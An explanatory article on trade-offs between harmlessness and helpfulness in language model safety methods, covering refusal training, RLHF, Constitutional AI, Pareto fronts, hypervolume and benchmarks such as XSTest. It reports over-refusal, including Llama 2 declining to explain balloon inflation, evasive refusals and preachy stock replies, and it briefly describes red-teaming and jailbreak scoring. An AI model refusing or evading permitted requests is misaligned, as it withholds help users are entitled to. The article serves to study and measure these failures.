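# Trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness in language model safety methods

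## Why a safer model can be a less helpful one

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that turn one into an assistant train it further to do what people ask. They also add safety methods, which are training or engineering meant to stop it from assisting crimes, abusing people or causing other harm. A method that reduces harmful answers often reduces useful ones too, and much of the research on safety methods consists of measuring how much safer and how much less useful each method makes a model.

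The usual vocabulary comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. On its account, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as long as the task does no harm. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to aid a dangerous act. Askell and colleagues expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict, and they warned that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm, so neither word means much in an experiment without a specified test. Harmlessness here means how well a model avoids producing harmful content or taking harmful actions, and helpfulness means how well it does what a legitimate user asks, both as scored by a stated test.

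Someone who asks how to kill a Python process, an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), wants to stop a running program, and a helpful model gives the command. Someone who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), should get a refusal. A question about the most effective tactics of car thieves is harder, because a worried car owner and a thief could ask it in the same words. Researchers call such requests dual-use. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a policy that allows the model to answer the car-theft question with a broad overview of commonly known methods, but nothing more detailed.

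A model that declines the Python question commits an over-refusal, meaning it refuses a harmless request. Usually the request only sounds dangerous, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) had earlier called the same fault "exaggerated safety" and attributed it to models reacting too strongly to particular words. In its tests, one version of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon and dismissed the question as not meaningful.

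A harmlessness score does not penalise unhelpful answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al.) points out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. It would still come first on a test of harmlessness alone, so researchers judge safety methods on both harmlessness and helpfulness. One method beats another outright, which is called Pareto dominance, only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

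### The families of safety method

The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. Developers take a model that can already converse and train it further on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the model then refuses harmless requests too. A harmful request contains harmless wording as well as harmful wording, and the training links the refusal to both. If the data pair "how to kill my neighbour" with a refusal, "how to kill" can become a trigger by itself, and the model then refuses the Python question.

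Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers. A person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model (called a preference model in the 2022 papers) learns from many of these judgements to score any response, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards responses that score highly. When the judges are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With either method, the assistant learns whatever the judges rewarded.

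Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, built from much smaller matrices, so far fewer numbers need training. LoRA works with both refusal data and preference data, so readers cannot tell from the term "LoRA" alone what a model was taught.

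A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The developer adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, to make it refuse more often, for instance. It is hard to increase refusals of malicious requests alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' internal representations do not effectively separate malicious requests from wrongly refused ones. A crude push towards refusal would therefore increase refusals of both.

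Filters run outside the model. Some screen the request before the model answers, and others screen the answer before the user sees it. They leave the model's abilities unchanged, but when a filter blocks a harmless request, the effect for the user is still an over-refusal.

### The first measurements, 2022

Anthropic researchers measured the conflict in three papers in one year. The first, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), collected preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the *more* harmful response. The base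 set held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons, and later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on red-teaming. The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmless" and relied on the workers' intuitions. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

They then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model whose training simply failed to transfer would be right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing between two responses. Accuracy far below that means the model systematically rates higher the responses that the other group of workers would have marked down.

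Mixed data largely cured the problem, and large models coped better than small ones. In a second experiment the researchers kept the data fixed and changed the weight on harmlessness in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. A bigger reward model is presumably better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones, so it can apply a different standard to each.

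Early in the project, many of the assistants trained against such reward models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and learning to give it takes little more than recognising a harmful request, while helpfulness has no comparable shortcut. Their data added to the problem because the red-team workers picked the more harmful response, so the assistant learned what to avoid but hardly ever what a really good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts solved part of the problem.

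The same paper includes an early test of a filter that, in its basic form, needs no harmful examples. The filter measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts and flags the outliers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best version scored about 0.85, and it reached 0.94 when given ten harmful examples. Even at 0.94 the two groups overlap, so any threshold will let some harmful requests through or turn some harmless ones away.

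In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They compared a plain model, a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, a model trained with RLHF, and a model with rejection sampling, which generates 16 responses and keeps those that a reward model scores as least harmful. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger. Rejection sampling resisted attack best overall, but the researchers' impression from reading the transcripts was that it tended to do so by being evasive. They had already run into this problem while building the reward model, because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful.

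So the method with the best safety result in that study may have scored well partly by dodging questions, and the study had no separate measure that would have shown this. There is also some circularity in the harmlessness score, because it came from the same kind of reward model used to train the RLHF assistants. The attackers' own ratings of their success avoid that problem. Rejection sampling came out safest in those ratings too, but they show no clear trend with model size. Reviewers who reread a sample of the transcripts agreed only weakly on which attacks had worked (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is full agreement).

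*Constitutional AI*, the third paper, took evasiveness as the thing to fix. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that still declines harmful requests but engages with the user and explains why. They also wanted to do without human labels for harm, and used short written principles, the "constitution", in their place. Training had two stages:

1. A model trained only for helpfulness answers a red-team prompt, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from 16, and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt, over 182,831 prompts. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
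2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and another model picks the better of each pair according to a principle, again from a set of 16. These AI judgements on harm join 135,296 human judgements on helpfulness to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as before.

The trade-off appeared even in the first stage. With each rewrite, the answers scored higher on harmlessness and lower on pure helpfulness. The supervised model was less helpful than both RLHF baselines, and more harmful than the baseline trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

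The results changed in the second stage, when the constitutional models were less harmful than those trained on human feedback at the same level of helpfulness. They were also almost never evasive. The researchers compared the 52-billion-parameter models by plotting harmlessness against helpfulness at successive points in training. They used Elo scores, the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The scores come from 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots of models of various sizes. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and added stock reassurances to its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

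That result is real, but the comparison was not quite even. In these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human-feedback baseline was trained on older data, collected when workers judged responses only by harm, which in effect rewarded evasion. The new instruction probably also explains why the harmlessness gap between the two RLHF baselines shrank so much from the first paper to the third, and it means the two papers' scores can't be compared directly. The pool of workers and the underlying pretrained models had also changed.

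Later results have replaced all of these figures as a guide to current models, but the diagnosis still holds because stock refusals persisted after the 2022 models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 72% of them identical, and finds more varied and reasoned refusals in newer models. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced training on when to refuse with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a safe but useless answer receives a low reward.

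*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. It also multiplied helpfulness by safety, with unsafe answers scoring zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious requests lower every average because they leave little room for useful help. The models very rarely refused dual-use requests outright, and most of the points they lost on those requests were for answers that went too far. The prompts were synthetic and a model graded the answers, but the results suggest that answering ambiguous requests too freely is now a bigger problem than refusing them.

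### Over-refusal and lost ability

Safety training can make a model less useful in two ways that people often confuse. The model may refuse tasks it could have done (over-refusal), or it may get worse at doing them, for example by making more arithmetic errors or writing code that fails its tests. Researchers usually mean this loss of ability when they speak of an alignment tax or safety tax, although the term covers any loss of utility from safety training, where utility is whatever a study measures against safety. Some writers use the term more broadly still. *Code Red!* (2025) also counts the extra cost of development and the delay before release, separately from the tax on performance, but only the tax on performance is relevant to the comparison of methods here.

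In the earliest experiments, safety methods could make large models less helpful without reducing their general ability. Askell and colleagues used a long prompt of example conversations to make their models behave well, and found that small models got worse at tasks such as coding while large ones performed about the same with or without it. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models much worse, but 13- and 52-billion-parameter models modestly better, on tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion given without worked examples. Programming followed the same pattern. Yet the assistants from this line of work often refused to discuss controversial questions, which made them less helpful to users with sensitive but legitimate questions. A benchmark of general ability would not have detected this problem.

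The performance gain is weaker evidence about safety training than it seems, because the comparison was between a raw model and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers suspect that the gain in programming came from better instruction-following, which helpfulness data alone would teach. The human feedback came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from text unlike their own, and that mismatch may explain part of their loss in performance. Isolating the effect of harmlessness training would require giving the same ability tests to a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both, and counting refusals separately.

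## What it means for one method to beat another on two measures

Suppose researchers apply several safety methods to the same model and record two scores for each resulting model: the percentage of harmful prompts that get a safe response, and the percentage of benign prompts that get a useful answer. Higher is better on both. Sometimes one method scores higher on both measures, so it is better overall. More often one method is safer and the other more useful, so which is better depends on how much usefulness someone would give up for an extra percentage point of safety.

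### Dominance and the Pareto front

In symbols, with $s$ for a method's safety score and $u$ for its usefulness score, method X dominates method Y if

$$s_X \ge s_Y, \qquad u_X \ge u_Y, \qquad \text{and at least one of these is strict.}$$

If dominance did not require a method to be strictly better on at least one measure, two methods with equal scores would dominate each other. Li and Yao (2017) call this looser relation weak dominance in *Dominance Move*, a paper on comparing sets of solutions. The Pareto front is the set of tested methods that no other tested method dominates. A Pareto improvement is a change to a method that makes the new version dominate the old one.

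Here are five methods with invented scores:

| Method | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) | Useful answers to benign prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 85 |
| C | 78 | 80 |
| D | 95 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 88 |

B is two points safer and five points more useful than C, so B dominates C, and nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to use C. In every other pair, each method is ahead on one score. The front is therefore A, B, D and E.

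A method doesn't have to be very good to be on the front. D fails to help half of its benign users and is on the front only because no other method in the table is as safe. A model that refused every request would score (100, 0) and would be on the front for the same reason.

When a paper calls a method "Pareto optimal", its experiment can only show that no other method tested dominates it. If a method F at (85, 90) were added to the table, it would dominate B, C and E. Similarly, *PARM* (2025), a method for steering a model between helpfulness and harmlessness as it writes, had the best front of the four methods in its own tests. Within months, *MAVIS* (2025) reported a front that reached beyond most of PARM's points, and *UniARM* (2026) has since also reported a better front than PARM's.

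Dominance depends only on which method scores higher on each measure, so rescaling a measure doesn't affect it if the order of the scores stays the same. Averages, weighted sums and areas also depend on the size of the differences, so they only make sense if a step from 60 to 70 means as much as a step from 80 to 90.

### Mixing two methods by coin flip

E is on the front, but a simple mixture of A and B dominates it. If a coin flip decides whether each prompt goes to A or B, the mixture gives, on average, safe responses to (60 + 80)/2 = 70% of harmful prompts and useful answers to (95 + 85)/2 = 90% of benign ones. E also gives safe responses to 70% of harmful prompts, but it gives useful answers to only 88% of benign ones.

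A biased coin that picks B with probability $p$ gives

$$(s, u) = (60 + 20p,\; 95 - 10p),$$

which traces the straight line from A to B as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Anyone who has two methods can have every point on the line between them without any further research. A new method that falls below the line has achieved less than a coin, even if no single tested method dominates it. This makes the line a sensible baseline, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses it as one. It also shortens the list of methods worth keeping. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that, where random mixing is acceptable, decision-makers need only the options that are best for some weighting of the goals, because mixtures of those cover the rest of the front. In the table, those options are A, B and D.

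The averages assume that each user asks once. Someone with a harmful request can send it again and hope that the coin picks A this time. Suppose each method always treats the same prompt in the same way, and every harmful prompt that gets past B also gets past A. Then 20% of harmful prompts always succeed, another 20% succeed only when the coin picks A, and with $n$ attempts the safety score is

$$s_n = 100 - 20 - 20\,(1 - 2^{-n}).$$

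Safety is 70 after one attempt, 65 after two and 62.5 after three, and it falls towards A's own score of 60. If A and B fail on entirely different prompts, safety falls further, towards 40, because a persistent user eventually gets past the safeguards on every prompt that either method fails on.

Honest users can retry as well, so usefulness rises towards at least 95. If A and B fail on the same prompts, retrying moves the mixture's scores towards A's, and A does not dominate E. Whether the coin flip beats E therefore depends on how many attempts users get. If E itself answers at random, retrying will weaken it too. A developer could make the coin flip depend on the prompt's exact wording, so that a repeated prompt always goes to the same method, but a user can reword a prompt as easily as repeat it.

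### A method is a curve

Most safety methods have some setting that makes them stronger or weaker. Bai and colleagues, for example, varied the weight λ on harmlessness. A developer can also change a filter's threshold, lengthen or shorten a steering vector, or run any kind of training for more or fewer steps. Each value gives one operating point, and together these points form the method's curve.

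This is why comparing one point from each method often can't show which method is better. Suppose a paper reports only B for one method and only E for its rival. Neither point dominates the other. If a slightly weaker setting of B's method would score (70, 91), then B's method can match E and improve on it. If a slightly stronger setting of E's method would score (80, 87), then E's method can match B and improve on it. The two published points are consistent with both possibilities, so more points are needed to tell which is true.

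Some methods need many more training runs than others to produce a trade-off curve. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this difference, although it studies helpfulness against verbosity instead of harm. Its method can blend two preferences in different proportions, and the experiments test many blends. The competing approach, DPO on mixed data, gives one operating point per training run. The plot therefore shows a curve for the first method and a few dots for DPO. If the curve passes above a dot, the first method does better at that point. The empty space around the dot is not evidence against DPO, because the training runs that would have filled it were never done.

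With enough data points, we can tell whether a method moves along the trade-off curve or shifts the curve itself. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested many training configurations for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The results fell along a single line, with safety declining as helpfulness rose. The line had an R² of 0.77, meaning that it accounts for about three quarters of the variation. No configuration was a clear Pareto improvement, and optimising for both goals at once only produced another point on the line. However, some of the models that supplied the training data scored highly on both measures with a simple strategy, which was to gather information with their tools and then offer the user clear options instead of acting. The line therefore describes the results of those training runs and should not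 be read as the limit of what an agent can do.

Curves can also cross, so that one method is more useful when the safety requirement is loose and another when it is strict. A reader who knows the requirement can compare the curves at that level. Li and Yao extend dominance to whole sets. They call set P better than set Q if, for every point of Q, P has a point that weakly dominates it, and the reverse is not true. They add that, for the sets researchers obtain in practice, typically neither is better than the other.

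### Choosing a point with weights or limits

A developer has to release one operating point. The most common way to choose is to combine the two scores into a single number, which specialists call scalarization. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

$$w\,s + (1 - w)\,u, \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

With a weight of $w$ on safety, one point of safety counts as much as $w/(1-w)$ points of usefulness. Moving from A to B gains 20 points of safety and loses 10 of usefulness, so it raises the weighted sum when a point of safety counts for more than half a point of usefulness, which means $w > 1/3$. Moving from B to D gains 15 points of safety and loses 35 of usefulness, so it raises the sum only when $w > 0.7$. As $w$ rises, the method with the highest weighted sum is therefore first A, then B, then D.

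E never has the highest weighted sum, because it beats A only if $w$ is above 7/17, about 0.41, and beats B only if $w$ is below 3/13, about 0.23. Even at $w = 1/3$, where A and B tie on 83.3, E gets 82. As with the coin flip, this is because E lies below the straight line from A to B, in a dent in the front. Choosing the highest weighted sum with positive weights always gives a method on the front, since any method that dominated the winner would have a higher sum, but it never gives one in a dent.

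A developer can select method E by setting a minimum safety score, because E is the most useful method with at least 65% safe responses. Any method on the front can be selected this way if the minimum is set at its own safety score. No other method that meets this minimum can be more useful, since it would then dominate the selected method. If two methods tie for most useful, the developer should choose the safer one.

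Training a model within a limit on harm does not reward safety beyond that limit. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares its own training method with Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful within such a limit, and finds that Safe RLHF did little to improve harmlessness. The paper suggests that the starting model already came close to satisfying the limit, so training put almost no pressure on it to become safer. The paper did not test this explanation, but it is how one would expect a limit to behave. A developer who wants more safety has to tighten the limit.

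Weights and limits differ less in training than they seem to. One standard way to enforce a limit is to add a penalty for harm, raising its weight while the model breaks the limit and lowering it while the model stays within the limit. At any moment, the model is therefore being trained to maximise a weighted sum. If the only options were the five methods in the table, this procedure would keep switching between A and B and never settle on E.

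Random mixing changes the answer again, because sending a quarter of prompts to B and the rest to A gives exactly 65% safe responses and 92.5% useful answers, which is better than E under the same limit. Allowing mixtures removes any dents from the trade-off curve. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result for policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Weighted sums can find every policy that no other policy beats on all goals at once if policies may act at random, but can miss some of the optimal ones if policies must be deterministic.

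Measured fronts for language models can still have dents, even though the models normally choose their words at random. The theorem is about the best of *all* random policies, while training searches imperfectly and only among those that one network can represent. Straight stretches of the front cause another problem. At $w = 1/3$ every mixture of A and B ties, so the weight does not determine where on the line training ends up. Sweeping the weight may give a cluster of points near A, another near B and little in between.

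Other formulas can select a method in a dent without any mixing. Li and Yao describe measures that use the Tchebycheff function, which scores a method by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is (100, 100) and a shortfall in safety counts 0.4 times as much as one in usefulness, E's shortfalls of 30 in safety and 12 in usefulness both count as 12. The worst weighted shortfall is 16 for A and 15 for B, so E wins. The drawback is that someone has to choose an ideal point as well as the weights.

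### Hypervolume

When curves cross, researchers often want a single number for the quality of a whole front. The usual one is hypervolume, which with two measures is just an area. Pick a reference point $r$ that is worse than every method on both scores. Each method then defines a rectangle with $r$ at its lower left corner and the method's own scores at its upper right. The hypervolume is the area that these rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once:

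$$HV_r(P) = \text{area}\Big(\bigcup_{p \in P}\,[r_s, p_s] \times [r_u, p_u]\Big).$$

The hypervolume of A, B and D, measured from (0, 0), is 8,150. D's rectangle covers 95 × 50 = 4,750, B adds a strip of 80 × 35 = 2,800 above it, and A adds 60 × 10 = 600 above that. C adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle. E adds 30, even though choosing between two of the other methods by coin flip beats it, because hypervolume doesn't include the results that mixing methods can achieve.

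As *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) notes, hypervolume agrees with Pareto dominance, so a front that dominates another will not get the smaller area. The trouble starts when neither dominates, which is when people most want a number. Compare D at (95, 50) with a new method G at (60, 80):

| Reference point | D (95, 50) | G (60, 80) | Larger area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 95 × 50 = 4,750 | 60 × 80 = 4,800 | G |
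| (50, 40) | 45 × 10 = 450 | 10 × 40 = 400 | D |

The ranking has reversed even though neither method has changed. Li and Yao show the same reversal with sets of several points, where smaller scores on each measure are better. With a reference point of (11, 9), one set leads the other by 44 to 40, but with (10, 11) it trails by 48 to 49.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows a convention for choosing the reference point, which takes the worst score on each measure among the undominated solutions and moves a tenth of the range beyond it. For D and G, this gives a safety reference of 60 − 3.5 = 56.5 and a usefulness reference of 50 − 3 = 47. D's area is then 38.5 × 3 = 115.5, and G's is 3.5 × 33 = 115.5. This convention always produces a tie between two single points when neither dominates the other, so any preference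 between D and G in the table came from the reference point alone.

With larger sets the convention is more informative, but the reference point then depends on which methods are compared. Adding one extreme method can move it and change every method's area. Fixing the point in advance avoids this, but a method that falls outside the chosen region then counts for zero. Either way, hypervolumes from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference point and the same scales. *PARM* and *UniARM* both define the metric relative to a reference point without stating its value in the definition, so a reader cannot recompute their areas from the plotted fronts.

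A distant reference point also hides progress near the top of the scale. If a method goes from 99% to 99.9% safe responses at 80% usefulness, it removes nine tenths of the remaining unsafe responses, but its area from (0, 0) rises from 7,920 to 7,992, less than 1%. With a safety reference of 98.9, the same change makes the area ten times larger. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) gives a similar example and concludes that the reference point should be tight, meaning close to the scores.

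Li and Yao propose a measure that needs no reference point. Their "dominance move" is the smallest total distance the points in one set must move for that set to weakly dominate the other. D needs 30 more points of usefulness to match G, and G needs 35 more points of safety to match D, so D comes out slightly ahead. The measure avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference point, but it treats a point of safety as worth the same as a point of usefulness, an assumption few developers would accept without thought.

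### Sampling error

Everything so far has treated the scores as exact, but they are estimates from a finite set of prompts. If the true rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 prompts and a rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points in either direction. B's safety score could then be anywhere from 74.5 to 85.5, and C's from about 72 to 84.

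Whether B dominates C depends on the interval around each *difference* between their scores. With 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, and a separate sample for each method, B leads C by 2 ± 8.0 points on safety and 5 ± 7.4 on usefulness. Both intervals include zero, so the data do not show that B is better on either measure. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the leads are 2 ± 3.6 and 5 ± 3.3. B is then clearly more useful, but it may still be less safe than C, so dominance remains unproven. Narrowing the margin of error on safety to two points would take about 3,200 harmful prompts for each method.

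Testing both methods on the same prompts usually reduces the margin of error a lot, since only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful prompts, B alone is safe on 40 and C alone is safe on 20. B's lead is still 2 points, but the margin shrinks to about ±1.5, so the lead is statistically significant by the usual standard. If the counts are 140 and 120 instead, the lead is the same but the margin is about ±3.2. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only the two percentages.

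One method can also easily appear to dominate another by luck. If two methods have identical true scores and are tested for safety and usefulness on separate prompts, so that the errors are independent, each has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring higher on both measures, barring ties. One method will therefore appear to dominate the other in half of all such comparisons. No finite test can show that two methods are exactly equally safe, so it is sensible to state beforehand how large a loss would count as negligible, such as one point of safety, and then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

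Small tests are common because generating and scoring responses costs money. *MAVIS* compared its method with PARM on the first 100 of 1,500 available test prompts, which makes the standard error of an average nearly four times as large as it would be on the full set. The reported gains at the extremes of the front were big, 36% on helpfulness and 22% on harmlessness, so they may well hold on the full set. It is much less certain that each point in the middle lies beyond PARM's curve.

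Training the same method again with a different random seed gives a different model and a different front, and an interval over prompts does not capture this variation. The straightforward remedy is to repeat the training several times and plot the spread, for example by showing the median usefulness at each level of safety and the range across runs. Reporting the hypervolume with a standard error is less reliable. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* warns that the error can look extremely small even when the fronts differ in ways that matter, because a distant reference point makes nearly all the hypervolumes similar.

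### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and then choose one to use. If they choose the one with the best test score and report that same score, it will be too high on average. For example, 20 checkpoints might all have a true safety score of 80%. If each is tested on 200 prompts and the errors are independent, the best measured score will be about 85% on average, purely by chance. In practice the checkpoints share test prompts and much of their training, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller, though it does not disappear.

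With two measures, the same luck can make a trade-off appear where none exists. If those 20 checkpoints are equally safe and equally useful, and the errors on the two measures are independent, on average between three and four of them will form a Pareto front. These checkpoints were lucky on one measure or moderately lucky on both, and on a plot they will slope downwards as a real front does. The more checkpoints and settings a team tries, the further out its apparent front moves, which favours whichever method the developers spent the most effort on.

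The remedy is to choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and report their scores on another. The data for *PARM* and *UniARM* allow this, with 500 examples for validation and 1,500 for testing. To report a whole front, researchers can take the settings that looked best on the validation prompts, run them all on the test prompts, and plot every result, even if some settings now dominate others.

When a method has several adjustable settings, the choice of which settings to report can change its score a lot. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, varied two settings of their method and got hypervolumes from 219 to 329. Their main reported figure, 261, came from the default settings. Reporting the best result instead would have made the method look about 26% better, though the sweep used a coarser grid of preference weights, so the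 figures are not strictly comparable.

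## How the choice of tests and judges changes the ranking

Two methods can swap places when researchers change what they measure, even if every score is exact. A table in *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening among methods for making models follow a written safety policy. The simplest method puts the policy in the model's prompt every time it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. PolicyAlign instead trains the model to act as if the policy were there. A stronger model writes requests that break the policy, and the researchers keep those where the policy changes the model's behaviour most. The model then answers without seeing the policy, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of a copy that does see it.

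The results below are for Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B. Harm is the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over four test sets, so lower is better. Ability is average accuracy on three exams. XSTest is the percentage of safe but alarming-sounding prompts that the model answered in full. Higher is better for both ability and XSTest.

| Method | Harm | Ability | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
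| Original model | 19.32 | 24.74 | 92.0 |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.16 | 25.14 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.62 | 21.25 | 73.2 |
| AlphaAlign (reinforcement learning) | 6.05 | 23.37 | 82.4 |
| NSPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.35 | 24.30 | 83.6 |
| GRPO+Policy (reinforcement learning) | 5.61 | 24.77 | 79.4 |
| PolicyAlign | 4.73 | 24.82 | 90.0 |

When methods are compared on harm and ability, only PolicyAlign and putting the policy in the prompt are on the Pareto front. When XSTest replaces ability, all five trained methods dominate putting the policy in the prompt, and the original model joins PolicyAlign on the front because no method matches its XSTest score of 92.0.

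The XSTest gap is better supported than the ability gap. The prompt's lead of 0.32 on ability includes 11 more correct answers out of 500 in mathematics and about 4 fewer out of 198 in science, and these differences are well within sampling error. On XSTest, the prompt trails by 53 prompts out of 250, or 21.2 points, with a margin of error of about ±7. The ranking also reverses for Qwen2.5-7B, where the XSTest gap is only 3.6 points. For Qwen2.5-14B, PolicyAlign dominates the policy in the prompt whichever measure is on the second axis.

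Oddly, PolicyAlign leads to fewer refusals of safe prompts than putting the policy in the prompt does, even though it trains a model to imitate one with that policy in its prompt. This is probably because all the training requests are harmful, so the model is never trained on its teacher's responses to safe ones. Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### Harmful requests

One of the four harm sets in that table, StrongREJECT, comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, and the researchers suspected that many published jailbreaks produced useless answers. They collected 313 forbidden requests in six categories, such as violence and disinformation. Leading models refused all of them, and a person with internet access could have written a good answer to each within an hour.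 Older sets were built less carefully. In AdvBench, which Wu and colleagues also use, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Another set includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 readily answers.

StrongREJECT also has its own scorer. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is on five-point scales, which the scorer converts to a range from 0 to 1:

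$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer rated 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer that is vague and unconvincing. Measuring quality matters because Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant. When they checked the scorer against 1,361 answers that people had rated, it was off by 0.077 on average. A simple search for refusal phrases, which treats every other answer as a success for the attacker, was off by 0.58 on average, and its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking.

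A study that reports "StrongREJECT" results may have used only the benchmark's prompts, not its scoring method. Wu and colleagues instead measured the percentage of answers flagged by Qwen3Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content. It flagged LLaMA-3.2-3B's answers to 13 of the 313 prompts before any extra training and to one after PolicyAlign, so there was little room for improvement. Most of the variation in the harm column comes from WildJailbreak and Fortress, two sets of disguised requests. On WildJailbreak alone, supervised fine-tuning scores 9.50 against PolicyAlign's 11.18 (lower is better) and would join the Pareto front.

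*BeaverTails* (2023) supplies answers as well as questions. Its 14 categories of harm overlap, so one answer can count under several. Annotators called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category, and they ranked pairs of answers separately for harmfulness and helpfulness, as *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) explains. That paper's classifier marked 19% of the harmless answers as unhelpful.

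The human labels in BeaverTails apply to answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The test portion has 3,021 samples (*Granite Guardian*, 2024), and researchers can use it to check how well an automatic judge agrees with people. If they give the questions to a newer model, they need a person or an automatic judge to assess the new answers.

### Safe requests that look harmful

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, and they may be getting too easy for the best models, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). Because the set is small, a score of 90% on the safe prompts has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that developers cite XSTest to support the same kind of claim as tests of harm, although its safe prompts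 measure only over-refusal.

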